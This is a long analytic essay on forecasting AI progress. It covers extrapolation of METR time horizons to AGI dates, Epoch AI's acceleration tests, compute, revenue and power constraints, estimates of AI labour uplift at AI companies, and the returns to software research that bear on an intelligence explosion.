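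METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks. It finds that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The human times are mostly estimates, because timing four people on a single month-long task would take some 640 hours of skilled work, and a useful test needs dozens of such tasks.

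The other difficulty is that important parts of research have no answer a program can check. METR therefore added some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers graded the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". But there are only a few such tasks, and two grades are too few to fit a trend to. METR's Matt Putz called such work "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

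So the trend that forecasters extend is a trend in checkable technical work. In that field it has held up well.

### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, it takes $D$ months times the number of doublings still needed. With a present horizon $H_0$ and a required horizon $H^*$, the time left is

$$T=D\,\log_2\frac{H^*}{H_0}.$$

Claude Opus 4.6, the last model in the table, had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. That is still inside the range METR trusts, so it is a sensible starting point. If AGI requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, the horizon must grow by a factor of $2000/12\approx167$, or about 7.4 doublings. That would take 52 months at seven months per doubling, or 30 months at four.

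The doublings might also get shorter. Some people expect this because the planning and error-correction that a several-week task requires should carry over to a several-month one, though how the curve bends is in dispute. If the first doubling takes $D$ months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, then $n$ doublings take

$$T=D\,\frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9}.$$

With $D=4$ and $n=7.4$, that comes to 22 months. The table gives the results for this requirement and for one ten times as long.

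| Required horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | 4 months at first, each 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 7.4 | 52 months (June 2030) | 30 months (August 2028) | 22 months (December 2027) |
| 20,000 hours (about ten working years) | 10.7 | 75 months (May 2032) | 43 months (September 2029) | 27 months (May 2028) |

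Requiring a horizon ten times longer adds 23 months at the slow pace, 13 at the fast one and only about 5 if each doubling takes less time than the last. In that last case the total can never exceed 40 months, however long the required horizon is. The date also depends on the starting horizon. In March METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which delays the date by less than six weeks at four-month doublings. The full interval for Claude Opus 4.6 matters more, because it runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or nearly 15 months at the same pace.

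By November 2026, nine months after the starting date, the horizon would have reached 29 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 57 hours with a four-month one. METR reported a horizon of one working week, taken here as 40 hours, which lies between the two. METR measured the starting horizon and the November one on different tasks, so a new doubling time calculated from them would be unreliable. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40-hour horizon in November would grow to 2,000 hours by the summer of 2028, close to the date in the table.

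Cotra's forecast is a small test of this method. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and doubling it at the 2019–2025 rate gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a faster recent trend and guessed 24 hours, with an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 got halfway to the guess within weeks, and the November update put the best models at about 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend would have given a figure too low by a factor of two within a year. The error was in the doubling time, which is also the most important input over longer periods.

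### Whether any horizon amounts to AGI

People choose the task length that would count as AGI, whether 2,000 hours or 20,000, by imagining a job that an AGI ought to manage, such as a year-long research project, and counting the hours. METR's data doesn't show at what length AGI begins.

The horizon needed may be shorter, because a year-long project is mostly a collection of shorter pieces that a team of AIs could divide up. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can trivially split it, so solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task. A debugging job in which each fix reveals the next fault does count as long. If few jobs contain an unsplittable stretch of more than a month, a horizon of a month or two might be enough.

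Other considerations push the number up. METR's contractors start out knowing nothing about the project, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours, and an experienced employee may do it much faster. A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. At 80%, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about one hour, nearly four doublings below its 50% horizon. Reaching the same horizon at 80% would take 15 more months if horizons keep doubling every four months. Extending the fitted curve to 99% gives a horizon of about eight seconds, which mostly shows how little we can learn about reliability from the curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

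The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar exponential growth outside software but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. AGI has to cover virtually all of these tasks, so its arrival date depends on the fields that are furthest behind. If the last field's horizon is a thousandth of software's and both double every four months, that field is about ten doublings, or 40 months, behind.

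Recent data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between the horizons METR's chart implies and those on real work, even within technical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the chart with OpenAI's and Google's own figures for the work their staff give to AI. At 80% success, the real-work horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, according to Faisal. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) similarly found that none of the six models tried on Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

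If the gap stayed at 33 times, the method would still work with a fixed delay. The gap is about five doublings, so real work would follow the benchmark 20 months later. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, and if that continues, no fixed delay will correct the dates. The size of the gap is uncertain, because four months is a short record and a company's staff may give AI tasks that nobody could finish as described. I still expect better data to show AI doing worse on real work than on the benchmark, because METR also found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

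AGI may also require an ability that no horizon measures, however long. An AI might be able to complete any checkable project, whatever its length, but unable to tell which research questions are worth asking. Its measured horizon would then grow without limit while it still fell short of AGI. METR's evaluation-design task is an early attempt to test for such a gap.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

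Because the doubling time matters so much, we need to know whether progress sped up and whether it is still speeding up. A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so a good fit is weak evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore judges curves by how well they predict later results. The researchers fitted each curve to results up to a certain date, predicted the results after that date, then added one more result and repeated the process. Their main score was the typical error over the following six months.

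They did this for four measures of ability. The first was the ECI and the second METR's 50% horizon, on a logarithmic scale so that steady doubling makes a straight line. The third combined several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth came from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. The eight candidate curves, for ability $y$ at time $t$, were these:

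| Curve | What it implies |
| --- | --- |
| $a+bt$ | One steady pace throughout |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, then a different steady pace |
| A line with at most one bend | A steady pace that may have changed once |
| $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| $a+bt+ct^2$ | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | A pace that rises as a power of time |
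| $a+be^{ct}$ | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
| $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Infinite ability on a definite date |

Three of the four measures, all except WeirdML, sped up compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models best predicted those three. Reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, began to appear in 2024. They brought a one-off jump and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models.

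The best-performing curve describes a faster steady pace, not a rising one, which supports using a doubling time of about four months in the formula instead of seven. It doesn't rule out a rising pace, because several of the accelerating curves predicted each single measure about as well. METR had earlier found that, for models up to March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted the horizons much better than either a straight line or a curve heading for infinity. METR also considers a curve that levels off a poor fit, because it has seen no evidence that growth is slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously.

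The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hardest on those subjects, and a computer can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. WeirdML may not show the speed-up because companies haven't trained for its unusual restrictions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. There is therefore good evidence of acceleration on tasks with easily checked answers but little on other tasks, and the horizon data has the same limitation.

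### What keeps the trend going

Horizons have grown because companies have added more compute, money and research, and a forecast of steady growth assumes that they will keep doing so at a similar rate.

| Input | Growth per year |
| --- | --- |
| Compute used to train the largest models | About fivefold |
| Efficiency of algorithms and data | Fivefold to tenfold on central estimates, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold |
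| Revenue of leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini | 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, eightfold annualised in early 2026 |
| AI researchers | About 11% over the long run |

The compute figure comes from the International AI Safety Report, and the efficiency estimates come from METR's timelines note and Epoch AI. Davidson gives the long-run growth in the number of researchers, and Todd gives the revenue figures. Revenue matters because it pays for some of the compute and helps persuade investors to fund the rest. Total revenue growth is accelerating partly because Anthropic, whose revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, is becoming a larger share of the total, while OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold. This shift raises the overall rate towards tenfold even if neither company speeds up.

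Money looks like the firmest limit. The price of compute has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so fivefold annual growth in training compute raises the cost of the largest training run about $5\times0.7=3.5$-fold each year. At that rate, a \$1 billion run today would be followed by a \$150 billion run in four years and a \$1.8 trillion run in six. If prices stopped falling, the four-year figure would be \$625 billion. That is a real possibility, since Todd reports that compute prices had just risen 30% in four months, the first sharp increase.

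Revenue could keep up with spending only if AI did a large part of the world's work. An industry earning \$50 billion a year and growing 4.7-fold annually would earn about \$24 trillion after four years, around a fifth of what the world economy produces today. So either AI gets close to AGI before funding runs short, or spending has to grow more slowly.

Growth in compute also requires more electricity. Suppose the largest run draws 100 megawatts and chips do 40% more work per watt each year. If compute grows fivefold a year, the power needed grows about 3.6-fold a year, and after four years a single run needs 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors. A company can spread a run over several sites, but someone still has to build the power stations and grid connections, which usually takes years.

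Chips are also scarce, and training competes for them with paying customers. According to Todd, all the compute in the world could run the equivalent of only about 100 million human workers with GPT-5's abilities. If AI became as useful as a remote employee, customers would bid up the rent of a high-end chip from about \$2 an hour to perhaps \$50, roughly what an office worker costs. Higher prices would fund more factories and data centres, but until these were built, every experiment would cost more.

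A company can get round a shortage for a while by giving training a bigger share of its chips or letting a run last longer, but both have limits. The shift towards reinforcement learning may be another one-off gain. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a company can increase it fiftyfold by raising its share to 50%, without buying more chips. After that, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. If this shift caused much of the speed-up since 2024, the pace of progress could fall back towards the older trend even while total compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

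Better algorithms could make up for some of this, but they depend on the other inputs. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and some efficiency gains appear only at large scale. The number of researchers grows by far the slowest of the inputs in the table. At 11% a year, it takes over six years to double, while training compute doubles in just over five months. The leading companies have surely hired faster than the field as a whole, but largely from the same pool of people, which can't go on for long. AI agents could make up for the slow growth in researchers, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far they already do at one company.

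### What slower inputs do to the odds

Limits on money, power and chips would take hold gradually, probably around the end of the decade, when compute growth slows in METR's timelines note. The more progress a milestone still needs by then, the longer these limits would delay it. If the seven-month doubling time from the earlier table lengthened to 14 months at the end of 2029, a 2,000-hour horizon, nearly reached by then, would slip by about half a year, to late 2030. A 20,000-hour horizon would slip by almost two and a half years, to late 2034. With four-month doublings, both horizons would arrive before the slowdown, so it wouldn't affect either date.

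If we don't know how much progress AGI requires, its possible arrival dates have a lopsided spread. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI requires between zero and twelve further factors of ten in effective compute, with every amount equally likely. If effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, as in METR's note, it gains about 1.1 factors of ten annually, and each year carries a 9% chance of AGI. If growth instead drops to a doubling each year after 2030, the chance falls to about 2.5% a year from then on.

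| | Growth continues | Growth slows after 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of AGI from 2027 to the end of 2030 | 37% | 37% |
| Chance in each year after that | 9% | 2.5% |
| Median date | 2032 | 2036 |
| Date by which the chance reaches 90% | 2036 | 2052 |

The slowdown moves probability from the early 2030s to the following decades, without making AGI before 2031 any more likely. As a result, the next four years account for 60% of the total probability of AGI by 2040. Each of those years brings as much progress as nearly four later years. Someone with this view could reasonably prepare for AGI by 2030 and still expect to wait another decade or more if it hadn't arrived by the end of that year.

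## How much faster AI help makes AI research

AI could partly make up for a shortage of researchers, money or chips by doing some of the research itself. But the benefit shrinks at each step. Faster coding speeds up researchers by a smaller factor, because coding is only part of their job. Software progress speeds up less than the researchers do, because they still have to wait for experiments. Overall AI progress speeds up even less, because part of it comes from larger training runs. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that by April 2026 AI let engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic work 1.6 times as fast, but made AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

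### What a fourfold uplift means

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. People use the phrase for several quantities, which Greenblatt separates in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

| Measure | What a figure of four means |
| --- | --- |
| Serial | With AI, the staff achieve as much as they would without it if they did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings |
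| Parallel | With AI, they achieve as much as four times as many similar people would without it |
| Current work | Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI |
| Share of work | Nothing: this measure is a percentage, such as the share of code that AI writes |

Making researchers four times as fast (a serial uplift) is worth much more than having four times as many of them (a parallel uplift). Extra people have to explain things to each other, sometimes duplicate work, and can't start a step until the results it depends on are in. If a project has ten week-long steps that each depend on the one before, a team ten times as large may still take most of ten weeks, while people who work ten times as fast need one week if experiments don't slow them down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a tenfold uplift to putting every researcher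 in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much by hiring any number of people.

The current-work measure tends to overstate productivity gains because people change what they do once they have AI. Suppose an engineer finishes a normal 40-hour week's work in 25 hours with AI and spends the other 15 building dashboards that would have taken 200 hours by hand. Without AI, all this would have taken 240 hours, so the current-work uplift is $240/40=6$. But if the dashboards are worth only about as much as the normal work the engineer could have done with AI in those 15 hours, the engineer is $40/25=1.6$ times as productive. Greenblatt thinks answers of 3 to 20 on this measure are compatible with a serial uplift of about 1.6.

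The share of work that AI does is even harder to interpret. By May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. That doesn't make the engineers five times as fast, because they still have to specify and check the work, and they give AI the tasks that suit it best.

Serial uplift is also flawed, because it treats two situations as equivalent when they are equally productive but not alike. According to a comment on Greenblatt's post at Redwood Research, sped-up people without AI would still write less code than ordinary people with it, and would do more of other things. Serial uplift is still the most useful of the four measures for forecasting. From here on, "labour uplift" means serial uplift.

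### From faster coding to a faster researcher

Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. If the mix of work stays the same, a week's output now takes $0.5+0.5/8\approx0.56$ weeks, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code, and staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

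But researchers can change their mix of work as AI speeds up coding. When code takes little time to write, a researcher can try ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more code can replace other work. At $\sigma=0$, code can't replace any other work, and Amdahl's law applies exactly.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa uses this idea to interpret a figure from Anthropic, whose engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before coding agents. Let $\beta$ be the share of time that went on coding before AI, $g$ the speed-up per hour of coding, $U$ the labour uplift and $M$ the rise in code output. If researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done, and AI helps with nothing but code, then

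$$U=\left[\beta g^{\sigma-1}+1-\beta\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)},\qquad M=\frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}.$$

At $\sigma=1$ these reduce to $M=g$ and $U=M^{\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$ and $M=8$, the uplift is $\sqrt8\approx2.8$. Other values of $\sigma$ give different explanations for the same rise in output:

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
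| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When $\sigma$ is low, extra code is worth little without other work, so researchers move their time elsewhere, and an eightfold rise in code output requires coding to have become enormously faster. Kwa considers values of $\sigma$ below 0.5 implausible because they require coding to be more than 23 times as fast. At $\sigma=0$, code output could at most have doubled. When $\sigma$ is high, extra code is valuable and researchers spend nearly all their time producing it, so a modest speed-up per hour is enough. The uplift is similar in both cases.

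The close agreement is partly luck, because the effect of $\sigma$ nearly cancels out when $M$ is close to $e^2$, or about 7.4. If code output had risen twentyfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 at $\sigma=0.5$ and 6.0 at $\sigma=2$. The method will become less informative if code output keeps growing.

The bigger problem is that the new code may not be as good as the old. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa finds that if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. In an early-2025 METR experiment, ten open-source developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for this as well lowers the uplift to about 2.

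Some of the code is also barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing a project's dependencies and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. The formulas assume that people wouldn't waste time on such things, but they may because writing code with AI is fun. Someone convinced that code can't replace thinking could reverse Kwa's argument and conclude that much of the eightfold rise is waste. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that without padding and nearly worthless code, the real increase may be closer to 2.5-fold, which would make the uplift only about 1.6.

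Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of 2.5 from coding agents alone. Help with other work would add to that. If AI made everything else 1.3 times as fast, an uplift of 2.8 would become 3.2. On this evidence, Rush's objection seems strong enough to make any estimate from 1.5 to 3 reasonable for mid-2026.

### From a faster researcher to faster AI progress

In Greenblatt's model, if labour uplift is $L$ and a company has $C$ times as much experiment compute as before, software progress is faster by a factor of

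$$S=L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}.$$

The exponents add up to 1 because research should go four times as fast if the people and the experiments both run four times as fast. Economists call this kind of formula a Cobb–Douglas function. Each 1% of extra labour speeds up software progress by about 0.55%, however much labour there already is. The formula gives the immediate effect on the pace, before ideas get harder to find. Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement and trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

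With experiment compute unchanged, a fourfold labour uplift makes software progress $4^{0.55}\approx2.1$ times as fast. To get the effect on overall progress, Greenblatt assumes that about two thirds of past progress came from software and one third from larger training runs. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add up when measured in factors of ten. Suppose effective compute used to grow by one factor of ten a year, with 0.67 of that from software and 0.33 from training compute. The uplift raises the software part to 1.43 and leaves the training part alone, for a total of 1.76. Effective compute then grows about 58-fold a year instead of tenfold. In general, the overall pace rises by a factor of

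$$A=\tfrac23\,L^{0.55}+\tfrac13.$$

When AI help is the only thing that has changed, $A$ is the AI-attributable acceleration. It is much less familiar than labour uplift, and people easily confuse the two. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold is a far bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress requires a labour uplift of about 3.7, while a labour uplift of 1.7 speeds up overall progress only about 1.2-fold.

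The software share is uncertain. In his other post, Greenblatt estimates it at perhaps 60% to 80%, which would mean a fourfold uplift accelerates progress by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. Epoch AI estimates that software gains are between twofold and fiftyfold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that range implies a software share of 30% to 71% and an acceleration of 1.3 to 1.8. Epoch AI also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Faster researchers may speed up that part less if it depends on outside experts writing examples.

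In April 2026 Greenblatt thought the labour uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55, which gives an overall acceleration of about 1.2. If the uplift had been four, Greenblatt would have cut the median estimated wait for an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3. Nearly all of that change would have come from learning that AI was already closer to the milestone, and little from expecting faster progress afterwards. Multiplying the pace of progress by $A$ accounts only for the faster progress, and omits the evidence that AI is already closer.

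### Working back from a doubled pace

Cotra works backward, asking how much faster a company's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of its overall progress. Anthropic treats such a doubling as a warning threshold in its safety policy, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Training compute hasn't sped up in this scenario, so software has to provide all of the extra progress needed to double the overall pace. If software contributed two thirds of the old pace, software progress must now be 2.5 times as fast, since $\tfrac23\times2.5+\tfrac13=2$. If it contributed half, it must be three times as fast. Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 matches those two shares. She widens it to between two and three because the overall speed-up might be less than double and AI might not account for all of it.

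To convert the software speed-up into a labour uplift, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so each has an exponent of 0.5. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times requires a labour uplift of four to nine times. This assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than it would have anyway.

Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. At the historical pace, growth in staff and compute offset this. Software progress at 2.5 times that pace uses up the easy ideas 2.5 times as fast, so research effort has to grow faster too. Suppose effort had to grow 1.6-fold a year to hold the historical pace, which is roughly what Kwa says a yearly tripling of compute provides. Holding 2.5 times that pace then requires effort to grow $1.6^{2.5}\approx3.2$-fold a year. If staff and compute still provide only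 1.6-fold growth, AI must supply another twofold a year, or about 1.26-fold in four months. Because effort grows only with the square root of labour, the uplift has to rise by a factor of $1.26^2\approx1.6$ in those four months, from 6.25 to 10, and reach about 26 after a full year.

Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift is now about ten, though she says it could be substantially more or less. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift close to that. The illustration also shows that a fixed uplift gives only a temporary doubling, so whether the speed-up lasts depends on how fast AI keeps improving.

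Other estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace vary widely. Greenblatt's exponents give 5.3, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Greenblatt reports that the figure is about eight in the AI Futures Project's model. Kwa gives 3.5, but that uplift doubles only the pace of software progress. It raises the overall pace only 1.7-fold when training compute is included.

In the spring, Anthropic gave a far higher estimate, saying that doubling the pace of progress would require about ten times the uplift it was observing. That would mean an uplift of about 40 if it was referring to its staff's fourfold estimate. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 40 makes overall progress more than five times as fast. For progress only to double, the labour exponent would have to be about 0.25. Either Anthropic thinks labour matters much less than Greenblatt does, or its survey measured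 something other than serial uplift. Greenblatt asked the company to publish its reasoning or have outsiders check it.

### If experiments matter more than labour

Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Keeping the software share at two thirds, they give very different answers:

| Labour exponent | Software speed-up from a fourfold uplift | Overall speed-up from a fourfold uplift | Uplift needed to double the overall pace |
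| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Some evidence favours the lower exponents. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint even if AI labour were abundant. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Spending also offers some evidence, because in a Cobb–Douglas model a company gets the most research for its money by spending on each input in proportion to its exponent. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was \$8.9 billion, most of it for research and development. That research and development spending covers training runs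 as well as experiments, so it is only weak evidence that the compute exponent is large.

The shape of the function may matter more than the exponents. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general function that lets the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute differ from 1. If it is 0.5, and labour and compute start with Greenblatt's weights, then with compute fixed

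$$S=\frac{1}{0.55/L+0.45}.$$

A fourfold uplift now makes software progress 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.5 times as fast. More importantly, the speedup has a limit, which it does not under Cobb–Douglas. Even infinitely fast researchers could make software progress only 2.2 times as fast and overall progress 1.8 times as fast, so AI labour could not double the pace of overall progress unless experiment compute grew too.

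Greenblatt thinks the truth is closer to Cobb–Douglas. One argument for this is that compute has been growing much faster than staff. If neither could replace the other, researchers should be the scarce input by now, and extra AI labour would help a great deal until it caught up with compute. But this argument concerns the next few-fold increase in labour, so it is weak evidence about a 30-fold or 100-fold uplift, where the two functions differ most.

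Experiment compute is also growing in practice. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates the company's compute spending for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly \$10 billion. Some of that growth continues the old trend, but any increase beyond the trend reduces the labour uplift needed to explain a given speed-up. In Greenblatt's formula, if experiment compute is double what the old trend would have given, doubling the overall pace takes a labour uplift of 3.0 instead of 5.3.

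*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. If Anthropic did so, an uplift of only 2.5 would have doubled the overall pace. Without the extra compute, that uplift would have raised the pace by 44%, so AI help alone explains less than half of the acceleration, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion. The argument is the most serious objection to Cotra's figure of ten because it doesn't require changing the exponents. But it needs evidence that experiment compute outgrew its old trend, since a company that already wanted all the chips it could get may not have been able to buy more.

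### If people overstate their own speed-up

People probably overestimate how much AI raises their productivity. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Their inexperience with AI explains part of that gap, and Anthropic's staff have far better tools and more practice than those developers had. But Anthropic expects its staff's true gains to be smaller than they report, and METR (2026) considers an earlier survey of them weak evidence, partly because the sample was small.

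Errors in reported uplift shrink when converted into estimates of overall progress. If people report an uplift of four and the truth is two, software progress is 1.5 times as fast instead of 2.1, and overall progress 1.3 times instead of 1.8. Cotra instead infers labour uplift from overall progress, so a small error in measuring overall progress makes a large difference to the inferred uplift. An overall pace of 1.5 times the historical one implies a labour uplift of 2.8, a doubled pace implies 5.3 and a tripled pace 12.4. Agreement between the inferred uplift and what staff report is therefore weaker support than it looks.

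Experiments can measure uplift without relying on self-reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares a newer model with an older one, so the uplift over working without AI could be much larger.

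## When faster research becomes an intelligence explosion

A fixed amount of AI help speeds up research only for a while, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to add more research capacity than the next improvement requires. Economists describe this balance with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for innovation in whole economies.

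### The growth equation

Let $A$ be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a company gets out of a given stock of chips, and let $R$ be research effort. Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

The constant $c$ only sets the units. The exponent $\lambda$ accounts for duplicated work. At $\lambda=0.6$, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At $\beta=0$, a constant staff would improve software by the same percentage every year. When $\beta$ is above 0, that percentage falls as $A$ rises.

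While people do the research, $R$ depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, $R$ depends on $A$, because software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. Putting $A$ in place of $R$ gives the growth rate

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

The returns to software research are the ratio $r=\lambda/\beta$. As software improves, growth speeds up if $r$ is greater than 1 and slows down if $r$ is less than 1.

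Forecasters can estimate $r$ from data on the years when people did the research. If efficiency grew at a steady rate $g_A$ while effort grew at $g_R$, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, so $\lambda g_R=\beta g_A$ and $r=g_A/g_R$. This means $r$ is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose $\lambda=0.6$ and the first doubling of $A$ after automation takes four months. Each later doubling takes $2^{\lambda(1/r-1)}$ times as long as the one before.

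| $r$ | Change in doubling time at each step | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 13% shorter | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 1 | None | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.7 | 20% longer | 20 months | 101 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold, which is roughly three years of progress at the old pace. Making that progress in 23 months is not very dramatic. But at $r=1.5$, all the later doublings, however many there are, would together take less than eight more months.

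### Estimates of r

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) compares how fast efficiency doubled in several fields of software with how fast research inputs grew. Tadepalli lists the paper's range for $r$ as 1 to 4.

The most detailed data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play and how many tests they ran. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) converts the gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and estimates the returns to software R&D at 0.83. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, the median estimates were above 1, but not statistically significantly so. Each of those estimates relied on only an average growth rate,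 which amounts to a single data point.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) added language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Range | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
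| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Cost of running language models, with training data as a check | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

These values are high compared with the median of about 0.25 that Epoch AI found for the US economy as a whole. Returns to research effort are clearly higher in software than in most research, but the estimates don't establish whether those returns are above or below 1.

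The language-model estimate is the highest but also one of the least reliable, because paper counts miss ideas borrowed from other fields and everything the companies don't publish. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated $r$ from OpenAI's inputs from late 2022, when its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighted by their shares of spending, these inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year while efficiency grew threefold, so $r$ is about 0.96. This measure leaves out the academic research that OpenAI also uses. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise $r$.

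Uncertainty about how fast efficiency has grown is a bigger problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which makes $r$ exactly 1. Epoch AI's range for efficiency growth runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, which would put $r$ between 0.6 and 3.6 for the same research inputs. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software explosion can happen, while learning the other five parameters in the calculation would together remove 24%.

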